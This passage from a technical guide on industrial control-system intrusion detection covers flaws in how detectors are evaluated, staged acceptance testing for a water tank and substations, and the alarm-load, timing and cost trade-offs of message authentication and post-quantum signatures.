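A random split, like the one Ozbek and colleagues used, puts near-copies of the test readings in the training data, so a detector that has only memorised examples appears to recognise new attacks. In the RWTH Aachen University doctoral thesis *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, Wolsing (2026) used Modbus messages from a gas system to measure how much two classifiers depend on the attack examples in their training data. One classifier, a random forest, found 99% of the attack messages after training on all the available attack examples, but only about 44% after training on 5,000 of them.

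Choosing a threshold on the test data also makes a detector look better than it would in a plant, which has no such data when it sets its alarms. *RATFM* (2025) rejects point adjustment but calculates its threshold from the scores in the test data. Other settings can matter just as much. When Wolsing varied TABOR's settings on SWaT, its F1 ranged from 0.07 to 0.79, with a median of 0.15. If a publication gives only the best result, readers can't tell how hard it would be for a utility to reproduce.

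Some attacks in the datasets are also too easy to detect. SIMPLE, the set of four basic rules from the comparison with GeCo, found 27 of SWaT's 36 attacks, while twelve published detectors that are more complex found 25 on average. One of the four rules, which checks only whether a value leaves the range seen in training by a generous margin, found 24 on its own.

Labels cause errors too. In one SWaT attack, the attacker overfills a tank by holding a valve open, and the level stays too high for a while after the labelled period ends. An alarm during that time is reasonable but counts as false. The 60-second margin in the GeCo comparison allows for this, and Wolsing notes that other researchers have ignored a full hour after each attack.

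A single label for all attacks hides which kinds a detector handles badly. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) sorted stretches of 60 readings by their most prominent behaviour, such as drift, spikes or repetition. On the SWaT dataset, a random forest had an average F1 of 0.85 at separating attacks from normal operation, but 0.38 at naming the behaviour. Naming is a harder task, so the drop doesn't mean that the classifier missed more attacks. Repetition dominated in the WADI dataset, while drift and oscillation were prominent in the HAI dataset, so a good score on one is weak evidence that a detector will catch the faults that matter at another plant.

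Several recent studies avoid some of these errors:

- *PhaseNet++* (2026) uses no point adjustment and sets its threshold on separate validation data.
- *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) calibrates on normal training data only. For SWaT, it keeps the last fifth of the normal record for testing, which preserves the order in time.
- *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) removes duplicate records and fixes the thresholds of its conventional classifiers before the test.
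- *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) trains a detector on SWaT and tests it on WADI without retraining, a demanding test of transfer. However, attacks make up 60% of its WADI test data, so an alarm that never stopped would have an F1 of 0.75.

Attacks are far rarer at a real plant than in any of these test sets, so a detector's precision is lower there. In *PhaseNet++*, 546 of the 2,626 test windows contain attacks. A detector that flagged 90% of attack windows and 2% of normal ones would have a precision of 0.92 on that test set. At a plant where one window in a thousand contains an attack, the same detector's precision would be 0.04, meaning 24 of every 25 alarms would be false.

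### Blind spots and poor transfer between plants

Lenz, Raab and colleagues at RWTH Aachen tried to build one detector for both network traffic and the physical process in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (2026). Their method needed categories instead of continuous values, for example "high" instead of 4.60 metres. They compared several ways of forming the categories, and the best one depended on the metric. Categories based on quantiles, which put equal numbers of readings in each group, gave an accuracy of 0.77 and a precision of 0.71, but a recall that rounds to zero. The detector missed almost all attacks, and a buyer who saw only the accuracy and precision would not know this.

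The researchers then tried a large language model, hoping to avoid choosing settings by hand. Monitoring all of SWaT required more than their 96 gigabytes of graphics memory. When they ran the model on separate parts of the plant, it raised alarms almost constantly, except in one part whose values vary little. The experiment was exploratory, and another model might do better.

Their third experiment concerned detectors that learn the normal time between messages. In a simulated plant, messages on one wired link arrived every 46.06 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Over a disturbed wireless link, the average was almost the same, at 45.97, but the standard deviation rose to 1.47. A detector trained on the wired link could mistake the disturbance for an attack. Lenz and colleagues didn't count the false alarms this would cause, but a plant that switches to wireless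 should repeat its tests.

Wolsing studied how well detectors developed for one plant work on another. Of the 609 publications on industrial intrusion detection in his survey, 509 used a single dataset. He reimplemented four detectors that their developers had tested on SWaT, retrained them for three other datasets, and looked for suitable settings with what he calls reasonable effort. The table shows the share of attacks each detector found, with its F1 in brackets, and includes SIMPLE for comparison.

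| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2SeqNN | 75% (0.18) | 64% (0.21) | 26% (0.06) | 14% (0.10) |
| TABOR | 56% (0.78) | 57% (0.27) | 46% (0.09) | 14% (0.13) |
| PASAD | 44% (0.45) | 36% (0.20) | 16% (0.05) | 79% (0.29) |
| Invariant | 86% (0.81) | 43% (0.35) | 50% (0.16) | 100% (0.34) |
| SIMPLE | 75% (0.78) | 64% (0.50) | 88% (0.55) | 71% (0.47) |

The average F1 of the first four detectors fell from 0.55 on SWaT to 0.25 on WADI, 0.21 on BATADAL and 0.09 on HAI. Part of the fall may come from the datasets, because F1 also depends on how common attacks are. But all four detectors also found a smaller share of the attacks on HAI. Invariant's 100% on BATADAL is not a success, because it raised 865 false alarms there.

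SIMPLE carried over much better, which supports starting with simple checks at the tank. As with GeCo, the comparison with reimplemented competing methods somewhat favours SIMPLE. Wolsing also excluded seven of SWaT's 51 sensors and actuators from SIMPLE because their behaviour changed after the training period, but a utility can't know in advance which of its sensors will change.

### Five stages of testing

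The utility should test the installation in stages, starting where a mistake can do no harm. The limits in the table are examples for the tank.

| Stage | What to measure | Reason to reject |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay of stored data | False alarms per day in each operating mode; recorded faults found | More than one false alarm a week; the burst main in May goes unnoticed |
| 2. Simulator with inserted faults | Detection by type and size of fault; delay; chosen fallback | A frozen gauge at night takes more than 5 minutes to detect |
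| 3. Real hardware off line | Delay from sensor to alarm; fallback from every mode; response to forged messages | The pump keeps running with the 4.80-metre float switch raised |
| 4. Alongside the live plant, without acting | False alarms per day; modes covered; commands the model would have sent | A proposed schedule would take the level outside 1.00 to 4.70 metres |
| 5. Live operation | The same figures every month; missed faults; overrides | Any result worse than the limits agreed for the review |

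The utility replays weeks of data that it did not use to build the baseline or set the thresholds. It should count each unbroken alarm once, however long it lasts, because an operator has to investigate it only once. If false alarms occur at random and there are none in *T* days, the true rate is below 3 ÷ *T* a day with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one a week therefore takes at least 21 days without a false alarm.

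Tests should run all the checks together, because their false alarms add up. Wolsing ran nine detectors on SWaT and counted an alarm from any of them. Together, the detectors found only two more attacks than GeCo alone, but they raised 152 false alarms in about four days, while GeCo raised 4.

Stored data doesn't change when the model acts, so if the model starts the pump during a replay, the recorded level doesn't rise. The next stage therefore needs a simulator. For the tank, this can be the balance equation with noise copied from real residuals, because artificially smooth noise would make the checks look better than they are.

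The tester writes down beforehand which check should respond to each fault and how fast. With 90 cubic metres an hour coming in and 60 going out, the cumulative sum should detect a frozen gauge after about 11 minutes. If it takes half an hour, the check may be using the 15-minute averages. If a gauge has always read 0.40 metres low, the comparison with a second gauge should raise an alarm, but the balance check should not.

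The tester should run many trials of each type of fault, varying its size, the starting level and the operating mode. If the checks catch 29 out of 29 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of such faults. The tester should keep some cases secret from the supplier. To test against an attacker who knows the checks' settings, the tester instead measures the largest error that the attacker can hide for an hour.

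The hardware stage uses a spare controller, gateway and gauge on a workbench. The tester feeds 14.24 milliamps into the controller and checks that the model receives 320 cubic metres. The tester then cuts the cable, disconnects the network and restarts the controller in each operating mode. To test the fallback, the tester raises each float switch by hand while the controller keeps commanding the pump to run.

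In the fourth stage, the model and its checks receive live readings, but the existing control system keeps running the pump. Too few real faults occur in a few weeks to measure detection, so this stage mainly measures false alarms. Staff can create a few harmless faults, for example by unplugging the gauge for ten minutes while somebody watches the water. They should also schedule a tank cleaning during this period. The software should withdraw the model whenever the plant enters a mode that the tests have not covered.

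When the model goes live, the utility sets a review date, for instance three months later. At the review, staff compare the alarm log with repairs and dipstick readings to find faults that the checks missed. After a new gauge, a software update or a switch to wireless, the utility repeats the affected stages without waiting for the review.

### Testing signatures, certificates and clocks

The tester has to confirm that valid messages pass and bad ones fail, because a system that rejects everything would pass a test made up only of forgeries.

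| Test | What the tester does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Altered file | Changes one level in a copy of the training data from 3.25 to 2.85 metres | Training stops, and the log names the file |
| Old file | Substitutes withdrawn version 5, which still has a valid signature | The software rejects it because version 7 is current |
| Altered message | Changes one digit in a level reading | The receiver ignores the reading, and the pump stays under control |
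| Expired certificate | Lets the test gauge's certificate run out | The reading arrives with a warning, and somebody gets a renewal notice |
| Revoked key | Revokes the gauge's certificate, then sends a correctly signed reading | Every receiver rejects it |
| Wrong clock | Sets the receiver's clock back ten minutes and delivers a reading that is ten minutes old | An alarm about the clock; the model doesn't use the reading |

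A test of a revoked key must use a reading correctly signed with that key, so that the receiver can reject the reading only by checking whether the certificate is still valid. The tester should measure the time from revocation until every receiver rejects the key, because a thief can use a stolen key during that time. The tester should also repeat the test with the certificate server disconnected.

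In the clock test, the tester has to hold back the original message. Otherwise the receiver may reject the late copy for its repeated sequence number, and the tester learns nothing about the clock. Cutting the controller's power is also a useful way to check whether its clock returns to 1970 and what happens to its certificates.

### Acceptance checklist

The utility should accept the installation only if its own tests show that:

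- the checks detect every agreed type of fault within the tolerable delay in the input inventory
- false alarms stay below the agreed number per day in each operating mode
- the fallback works from every mode, with the controller and the network disconnected
- altered files, revoked keys and wrong clocks produce the correct response
- a named person is responsible for the review, and its date is fixed.

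The supplier should hand over enough evidence for someone else to repeat its tests. Wolsing and colleagues set a good example with GeCo by publishing its code, settings, trained models and raw alarms. They couldn't distribute the datasets for legal reasons, so they listed the exact files to request from the publishers. With the trained models, rerunning the main tests takes about ten minutes of computing. For the tank, the supplier should provide:

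- the software version, settings and thresholds, and the data used to set them
- the test data or their exact source, with the dates that separate training from testing
- every alarm with its time, so that the utility can calculate its own scores
- results for each type of fault from at least two plants, with delays, false alarms per day and the number of runs
- the computing power needed to run and retrain the detector
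- written answers to three questions from Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*: which metric the supplier tuned the detector for, how it behaves when message timing changes for harmless reasons, and what it does in a plant state it has never encountered.

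## What the checks cost

A check can pass every acceptance test and still not be worth using. Staff have to investigate false alarms, each check delays the reading a little, and someone has to buy and maintain the equipment. At the water tank, staff time is the largest burden and computing time hardly matters. In an electrical substation, where a command to open a circuit breaker has to arrive within 3 milliseconds, computing time limits which checks are possible.

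### Small error rates and many readings

Suppose a plant checks 100 inputs every second and its detector wrongly flags 0.01% of normal readings. With 86,400 seconds in a day, that gives

100 × 86,400 × 0.0001 = 864 false alarms a day

or six every ten minutes. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide for the process industries, sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator's console and rates more than two as poor. The target assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process respond. Six alarms in that time would keep six people busy around the clock.

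The target also covers alarms about the process itself, such as one for an overfull tank. If the plant reserves a tenth of the target for input checks, those checks can raise about 14 alarms a day. The false-alarm rate then has to be 0.00017%, sixty times lower.

An average alarm rate also doesn't show how often alarms come in bursts. The guide defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes and recommends that floods take up less than 1% of the time. If false alarms arrive at random and average six every ten minutes, about 4% of ten-minute periods will contain more than ten. A real process upset makes this worse by adding alarms when the operator has the least time to handle them.

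Many plants had too many alarms before anyone added input checks. Honeywell's *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) cites a survey from 2000 by the UK's safety regulator, which found an average of about five alarms every ten minutes, when the industry guideline was less than one. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, operators had been ignoring 300 to 400 alarms a day before a fatal explosion in 1998.

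The IChemE limits suit large plants with a central control room, and the guide advises smaller plants to adjust them. The tank's operator is on call at home, and one alarm every ten minutes would mean 144 a day. The acceptance tests' limit of one false alarm a week is more realistic.

Rare events cause a different problem. Suppose a model makes one decision a minute, and the checks wrongly reject 0.1% of good inputs. That gives about 526 false alarms a year. If two real events occur in the same year and the checks detect 90% of such events, the expected number of true alarms is 1.8:

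share of alarms that are real = 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 526) ≈ 1 in 300

Halving the false-alarm rate would double the share of alarms that are real, while even perfect detection would raise it only slightly, to 1 in 264. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0003%. CISA therefore wants operators to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives.

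At ten minutes each, 526 alarms take 88 hours a year. A utility could spare that time, but an operator who has seen 200 false alarms in a row will probably not look closely at the next one.

### Trading alarms for delay

Software can combine flags before it alerts anyone, either by raising one alarm for each unbroken run of flags or by waiting until several readings in a row have failed. The table shows both rules applied to the plant with 100 inputs. One column is for independent false flags, and the other is for false flags that each have a 50% chance of being followed by another.

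| Rule | False alarms a day, independent flags | False alarms a day, flags that cluster | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag raises an alarm | 864 | 864 | None |
| One alarm for each unbroken run | 864 | 432 | None |
| Two flags in a row | 0.09 | 216 | 1 second |
| Ten flags in a row | Practically none | 0.8 | 9 seconds |

The clustered figures are more realistic, because a loose contact or a pump starting up usually disturbs several readings. A supplier who assumes that readings are disturbed independently will promise far fewer alarms than actually occur.

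Waiting for ten flags in a row delays an alarm by nine seconds in a plant that takes a reading every second, but by nine minutes at the tank, which is half the time the level takes to rise from the upper limit to an overflow. The rule also misses any fault that lasts for fewer than ten readings, and an intruder could avoid it by leaving every tenth reading unchanged. Requiring eight flags among the last ten readings makes the rule harder to avoid.

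Grouping alarms by cause helps more when a few pieces of equipment produce most of them. If the tank's gateway fails, the level and both flow readings fail authentication together, and the operator needs only one alarm, naming the gateway. Grouping adds no delay if the software shows the first flag immediately and attaches the others to it. HPOG describes a plant where nine alarms made up 85% of all alarm activity. In a student thesis on a site that had never managed its alarms, Snelgar found that fixing the worst alarms could cut the alarm rate by 40%. But grouping can hide a second, unrelated fault, so the operator should be able to open the group and see each reading.

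A cumulative sum reduces false alarms without a fixed waiting time. In the comparison of hidden errors at the tank, the single-reading test with a threshold of 4.3 millimetres and the cumulative test with separate sums for positive and negative residuals each give roughly one false alarm every six weeks.

If a fault shifts every residual by 2 millimetres, the single-reading test takes 93 minutes on average to flag it, while the cumulative test takes about seven. To match that speed, the single-reading test would need a threshold of about 3.1 millimetres, which would cause three false alarms a day. For a 10-millimetre shift, the cumulative test is one minute slower.

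### A timing budget for a tank and a substation

The time available for checks on the tank is calculated from the 18 minutes it takes to overflow at night. In a substation, the 3-millisecond limit applies to GOOSE messages, which protection devices exchange to report events and open circuit breakers.

In *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850*, Herath, Liu and colleagues (2025) timed two checks on IEC 61850 messages, a message authentication code (MAC) and a set of rules on sequence numbers and timing. The MAC check took 0.38 milliseconds on average and 0.64 at worst. The rules took 0.25 on average and 0.40 at worst, and the two checks together took 0.54 and 0.88. The researchers ran the checks on a modest PC that simulated a protection device, without optimising the software, so dedicated hardware could be faster.

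| Step | Tank: gauge freezes at night | Substation: command to open a breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Gather enough readings | 3 minutes | None |
| Create and deliver the message | 5 seconds (assumed) | Under 1 millisecond |
| Check it | Under 0.1 seconds | Up to 0.88 milliseconds |
| Stop the pump | 5 seconds (assumed) | Does not apply |
| Total | About 3 minutes 10 seconds | Under 2 milliseconds |
| Limit | 18 minutes | 3 milliseconds |

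Both checks are worth the time they take in the substation because each misses attacks that the other stops. In tests by Herath and colleagues, the MAC check accepted a replayed message because its code was still valid, and the rules accepted a forged message with the right sequence number. When the researchers sent false messages 1,000 times a second, the rules no longer tracked the sequence correctly and began to reject genuine messages too. The combination stopped all three attacks but could only report a fourth, in which the attacker made the network drop messages.

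Learned detectors are harder to run within this time limit. Herath and colleagues write that such detectors have not yet been shown to detect and block an attack in time. Even GeCo, which needs less than two milliseconds, could use up two-thirds of the limit, though two milliseconds would make no difference at the tank. A substation can run a slower detector alongside the protection system to alert staff without delaying messages.

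### Why a signature on every message was too slow

To sign with RSA, a widely used signature method, a device has to multiply numbers several hundred digits long, thousands of times. A message authentication code (MAC) needs only a few passes of simple operations over the message. Three groups measured the difference on single-board computers, which resemble the processors in plant equipment more than servers do.

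*Authentication of Smart Grid Communications using Quantum Key Distribution* (Alshowkan, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports times for 256-byte messages on a Raspberry Pi. *Caching-based Multicast Message Authentication in Time-critical Industrial Control Systems* (Tefek, Esiner and colleagues, 2023) used a BeagleBoard, a computer similar to the Raspberry Pi. *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (Hussain, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports times for 120-byte inputs on a Raspberry Pi. GMAC in the table is a MAC built on the AES cipher.

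| Operation | Time in milliseconds | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Compute an HMAC | 0.0098 | Hussain and colleagues |
| Compute a GMAC | 0.0049 | Hussain and colleagues |
| Check an HMAC | 0.004 | Tefek and colleagues |
| Check an elliptic-curve signature | 2.5 | Tefek and colleagues |
| Create a GMAC, then check it | 0.89 + 0.93 | Alshowkan and colleagues |
| Create an RSA-2048 signature, then check it | 25.3 + 4.8 | Alshowkan and colleagues |

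Creating one RSA signature took more than eight times the total time allowed for a protection message. Faster processors did not solve the problem when the industry first tried signatures. The slides *Protecting Time-aware Real Time Traffic in the Smart Grid* list times for an operation with a 1,024-bit key of 6.8 milliseconds on one PC processor and 4 milliseconds on a faster one. With a 512-bit key, the operation took 1.5 milliseconds on the faster processor, but attackers can break keys that short.

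The two GMAC results differ by a factor of about 180, probably mostly because Alshowkan and colleagues used Python and Hussain and colleagues used C. A supplier's timing is therefore useful only if it was measured with the software and device that the plant will install.

Substations also stream current and voltage measurements, which leave even less time for checking. At 4,000 messages a second, a new one arrives every 0.25 milliseconds. A receiver that needs 2.5 milliseconds to check an elliptic-curve signature would receive ten more messages while it checked one, so its backlog would keep growing.

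Hussain and colleagues sped up the process with a lighter message authentication code, Chaskey-12, which took about 0.0005 milliseconds. They also applied it only to the fields that change from message to message, and had the receiver compare the others with stored values. Preparing and sending a message then took 0.072 milliseconds. That was fast enough for seven of the eight standard message formats, but not for the one that requires 96,000 messages a second, or one every 0.0104 milliseconds.

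MACs are fast, but they have a weakness when one device sends to many. *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (2025) points out that every device in a group holds the same key, so any of them can forge messages in another's name. Giving each receiver its own key avoids this, but the sender must then compute a separate MAC for each receiver. At 0.0098 milliseconds per MAC, this takes about a millisecond for 100 receivers.

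Because a breaker message has few possible contents, Tefek and colleagues propose that the sender compute the codes for the most likely ones in advance, then look up the right code when an event occurs. Preparing 32 possible messages took 0.21 to 0.25 milliseconds. The version for many receivers needs roughly synchronised clocks, and a message that nobody predicted still takes longer.

Signatures are fast enough for the tank. Even the slow RSA signature takes 30 milliseconds to create and check, which is 0.05% of the minute between readings.

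### The size of quantum-resistant signatures

The main problem with signatures that resist quantum computers is their size. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes below. A sample GOOSE message published by Tefek and colleagues is 185 bytes long.

| Method | Size in bytes | Compared with a 185-byte message | Status on 30 September 2026 |
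|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC, full length | 32 | 0.2 times | Standard |
| ECDSA (elliptic curve, not quantum-resistant) | 64 | 0.3 times | Standard |
| MAYO-2 | 186 | 1 time | Candidate |
| Falcon-512 | Up to 752 | 4 times | Standard not yet final |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 13 times | Standard |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 | 42 times | Standard |

An ML-DSA signature doesn't fit into an ordinary Ethernet frame, which carries up to 1,500 bytes. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Post-Quantum Distributed Quorum Signatures* (2026) notes that, of the signatures that are standardised or about to be, only Falcon-512 fits into a single network packet. MAYO-2 is far smaller, but a plant should wait for a standard. HAWK, another candidate, had survived two rounds of evaluation before researchers published an attack on it, and its designers withdrew it in July 2026.

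On slow radio links, the choice of signature can change the transmission time from minutes to hours. Żarski and colleagues calculated transmission times for LoRaWAN, a long-range radio network for small devices, at its slowest European setting, where a device may transmit only 1% of the time. An elliptic-curve signature would take five minutes to send, an ML-DSA signature 3.6 hours and an SLH-DSA signature 12 hours. If the tank's gauge used such a link, sending the elliptic-curve signature alone would take the full five minutes by which a level reading may be late.

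Żarski and colleagues recommend giving such devices a secret key at manufacture and leaving the large signatures to the gateway. The gateway also has to handle larger certificates. A chain of two ML-DSA certificates, with the signature that opens a connection, takes up about 9.9 kilobytes, compared with 350 bytes for elliptic curves. The tank's gateway handles these only when a connection starts, so an ordinary wired link can easily carry them.

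The checks also increase the size of stored records. The plant with 100 inputs produces about 3.2 billion readings a year, and an ML-DSA signature on each would take up 7.6 terabytes. A hash chain needs about 100 gigabytes for its hashes, and signing it once a minute adds 1.3 gigabytes.

### Equipment and labour

An operator with old devices can replace them or put a gateway in front of them. Help Net Security describes this as a choice driven by cost, and one expert it quotes recommends modernising in phases. At the tank, the operator could install a gateway now and choose a gauge with its own key when the present one wears out. Authentication in a substation also needs servers that issue certificates and distribute keys, which a single small site could hardly justify.

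Labour costs are easy to underestimate because they recur every year. Two certificate renewals a week, at an hour each, add up to two and a half working weeks a year, so software that renews certificates automatically soon pays for itself. A baseline built from operating data also needs updating, and if collecting, testing and approving each update takes three working days, two updates a year take six.

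An expired certificate can cost more than its renewal if the receiver stops accepting readings. Government buying guidance published by IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, recommends products that give a clear alert when a certificate fails but let critical processes continue. If the tank's receiver rejected the level reading, the pump would run on its float switches, and the utility would pay for more daytime electricity until somebody renewed the certificate.

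### Choosing checks for the tank

A check is worth buying if it prevents more loss than it costs. The expected loss from an input is

expected yearly loss = harmful errors a year × loss per error

The yearly cost of a check is

yearly cost = price ÷ service life + hours of work × hourly cost

where the hours include the time spent on false alarms. The figures below are invented, and a utility should replace them with its own repair records and quotations. They assume a service life of ten years and labour at €60 an hour. The errors are faults and processing errors. Manipulation comes later because its frequency is much harder to estimate.

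| Input | Harmful errors | Loss per error | Expected yearly loss | Left after cheap checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | One in 5 years | €40,000 | €8,000 | €4,000 |
| Outflow | One in 5 years | €5,000 | €1,000 | €500 |
| Inflow | One in 2 years | €1,000 | €500 | €250 |
| Demand forecast | Two a year | €200 | €400 | €200 |

The last column assumes that cheap software checks on all four inputs prevent half the losses. These checks test format, range, rate of change, frozen values and the water balance.

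| Check | Price | Hours a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap software checks on all four inputs | €2,400 | 17 | €1,260 |
| Two float switches wired to the pump | €3,000 | 4 | €540 |
| Second level gauge | €3,000 | 10 | €900 |
| Gateway that adds a MAC | €2,500 | 8 | €730 |
| Learned detector | €20,000 | 132 | €9,920 |

The software checks save €4,950 a year and cost €1,260, so the utility should start with them. They take 17 hours of work a year, including an hour for each of nine false alarms. If they raised 526 false alarms a year, the work would cost more than €30,000, three times the loss from all four inputs.

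After that, the level is the only input worth buying new equipment to check. If the float switches prevent 90% of the remaining loss, they save €3,600 a year and cost €540 a year. The savings figure assumes one harmful error every five years, which is a guess, but the switches would pay for themselves even if such an error occurred only once in 33 years.

The savings from a check depend on which checks the utility already has. A second gauge that prevented 80% of the remaining loss would save €3,200 a year if bought before the float switches. After the switches are installed, only €400 a year is left to save, which is less than the gauge costs. The utility should therefore calculate each check's benefit from the loss that remains after the earlier ones.

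A half-hour dipstick reading each month costs €360 a year, about as much as it could save on the level alone. It is still worth doing because it also keeps false levels out of the baseline, a benefit that is not in the table. Comparing the outflow with the existing district meters takes perhaps five hours a year, or €300, and pays for itself if it prevents more than 60% of the remaining loss from the outflow input. The inflow and the forecast need only the cheap checks.

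The software checks and float switches leave €1,350 a year in possible savings, and the learned detector would cost far more than that. The result might be different for a factory with hundreds of inputs, since one detector can cover many of them.

The utility can judge the gateway better by calculating how often an attack would have to occur to justify the cost. Suppose an intruder's false readings would cost €30,000 even with the float switches in place, and that the gateway would stop half of these attacks. Most of that sum would go on the investigation and a day of disrupted supply. The gateway is then worth buying if the utility expects an attack more often than once in about 20 years. Nobody can estimate that frequency well for one small tank. If the same gateway also serves a neighbouring pumping station at no extra cost, the tank's share of the cost halves, and one attack in 41 years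 is enough to justify it.

Comparing costs suits losses that a utility can pay for. Where a false reading could kill somebody, the utility should base the required protection on the safety assessment, and can then compare costs to choose among the designs that provide it.
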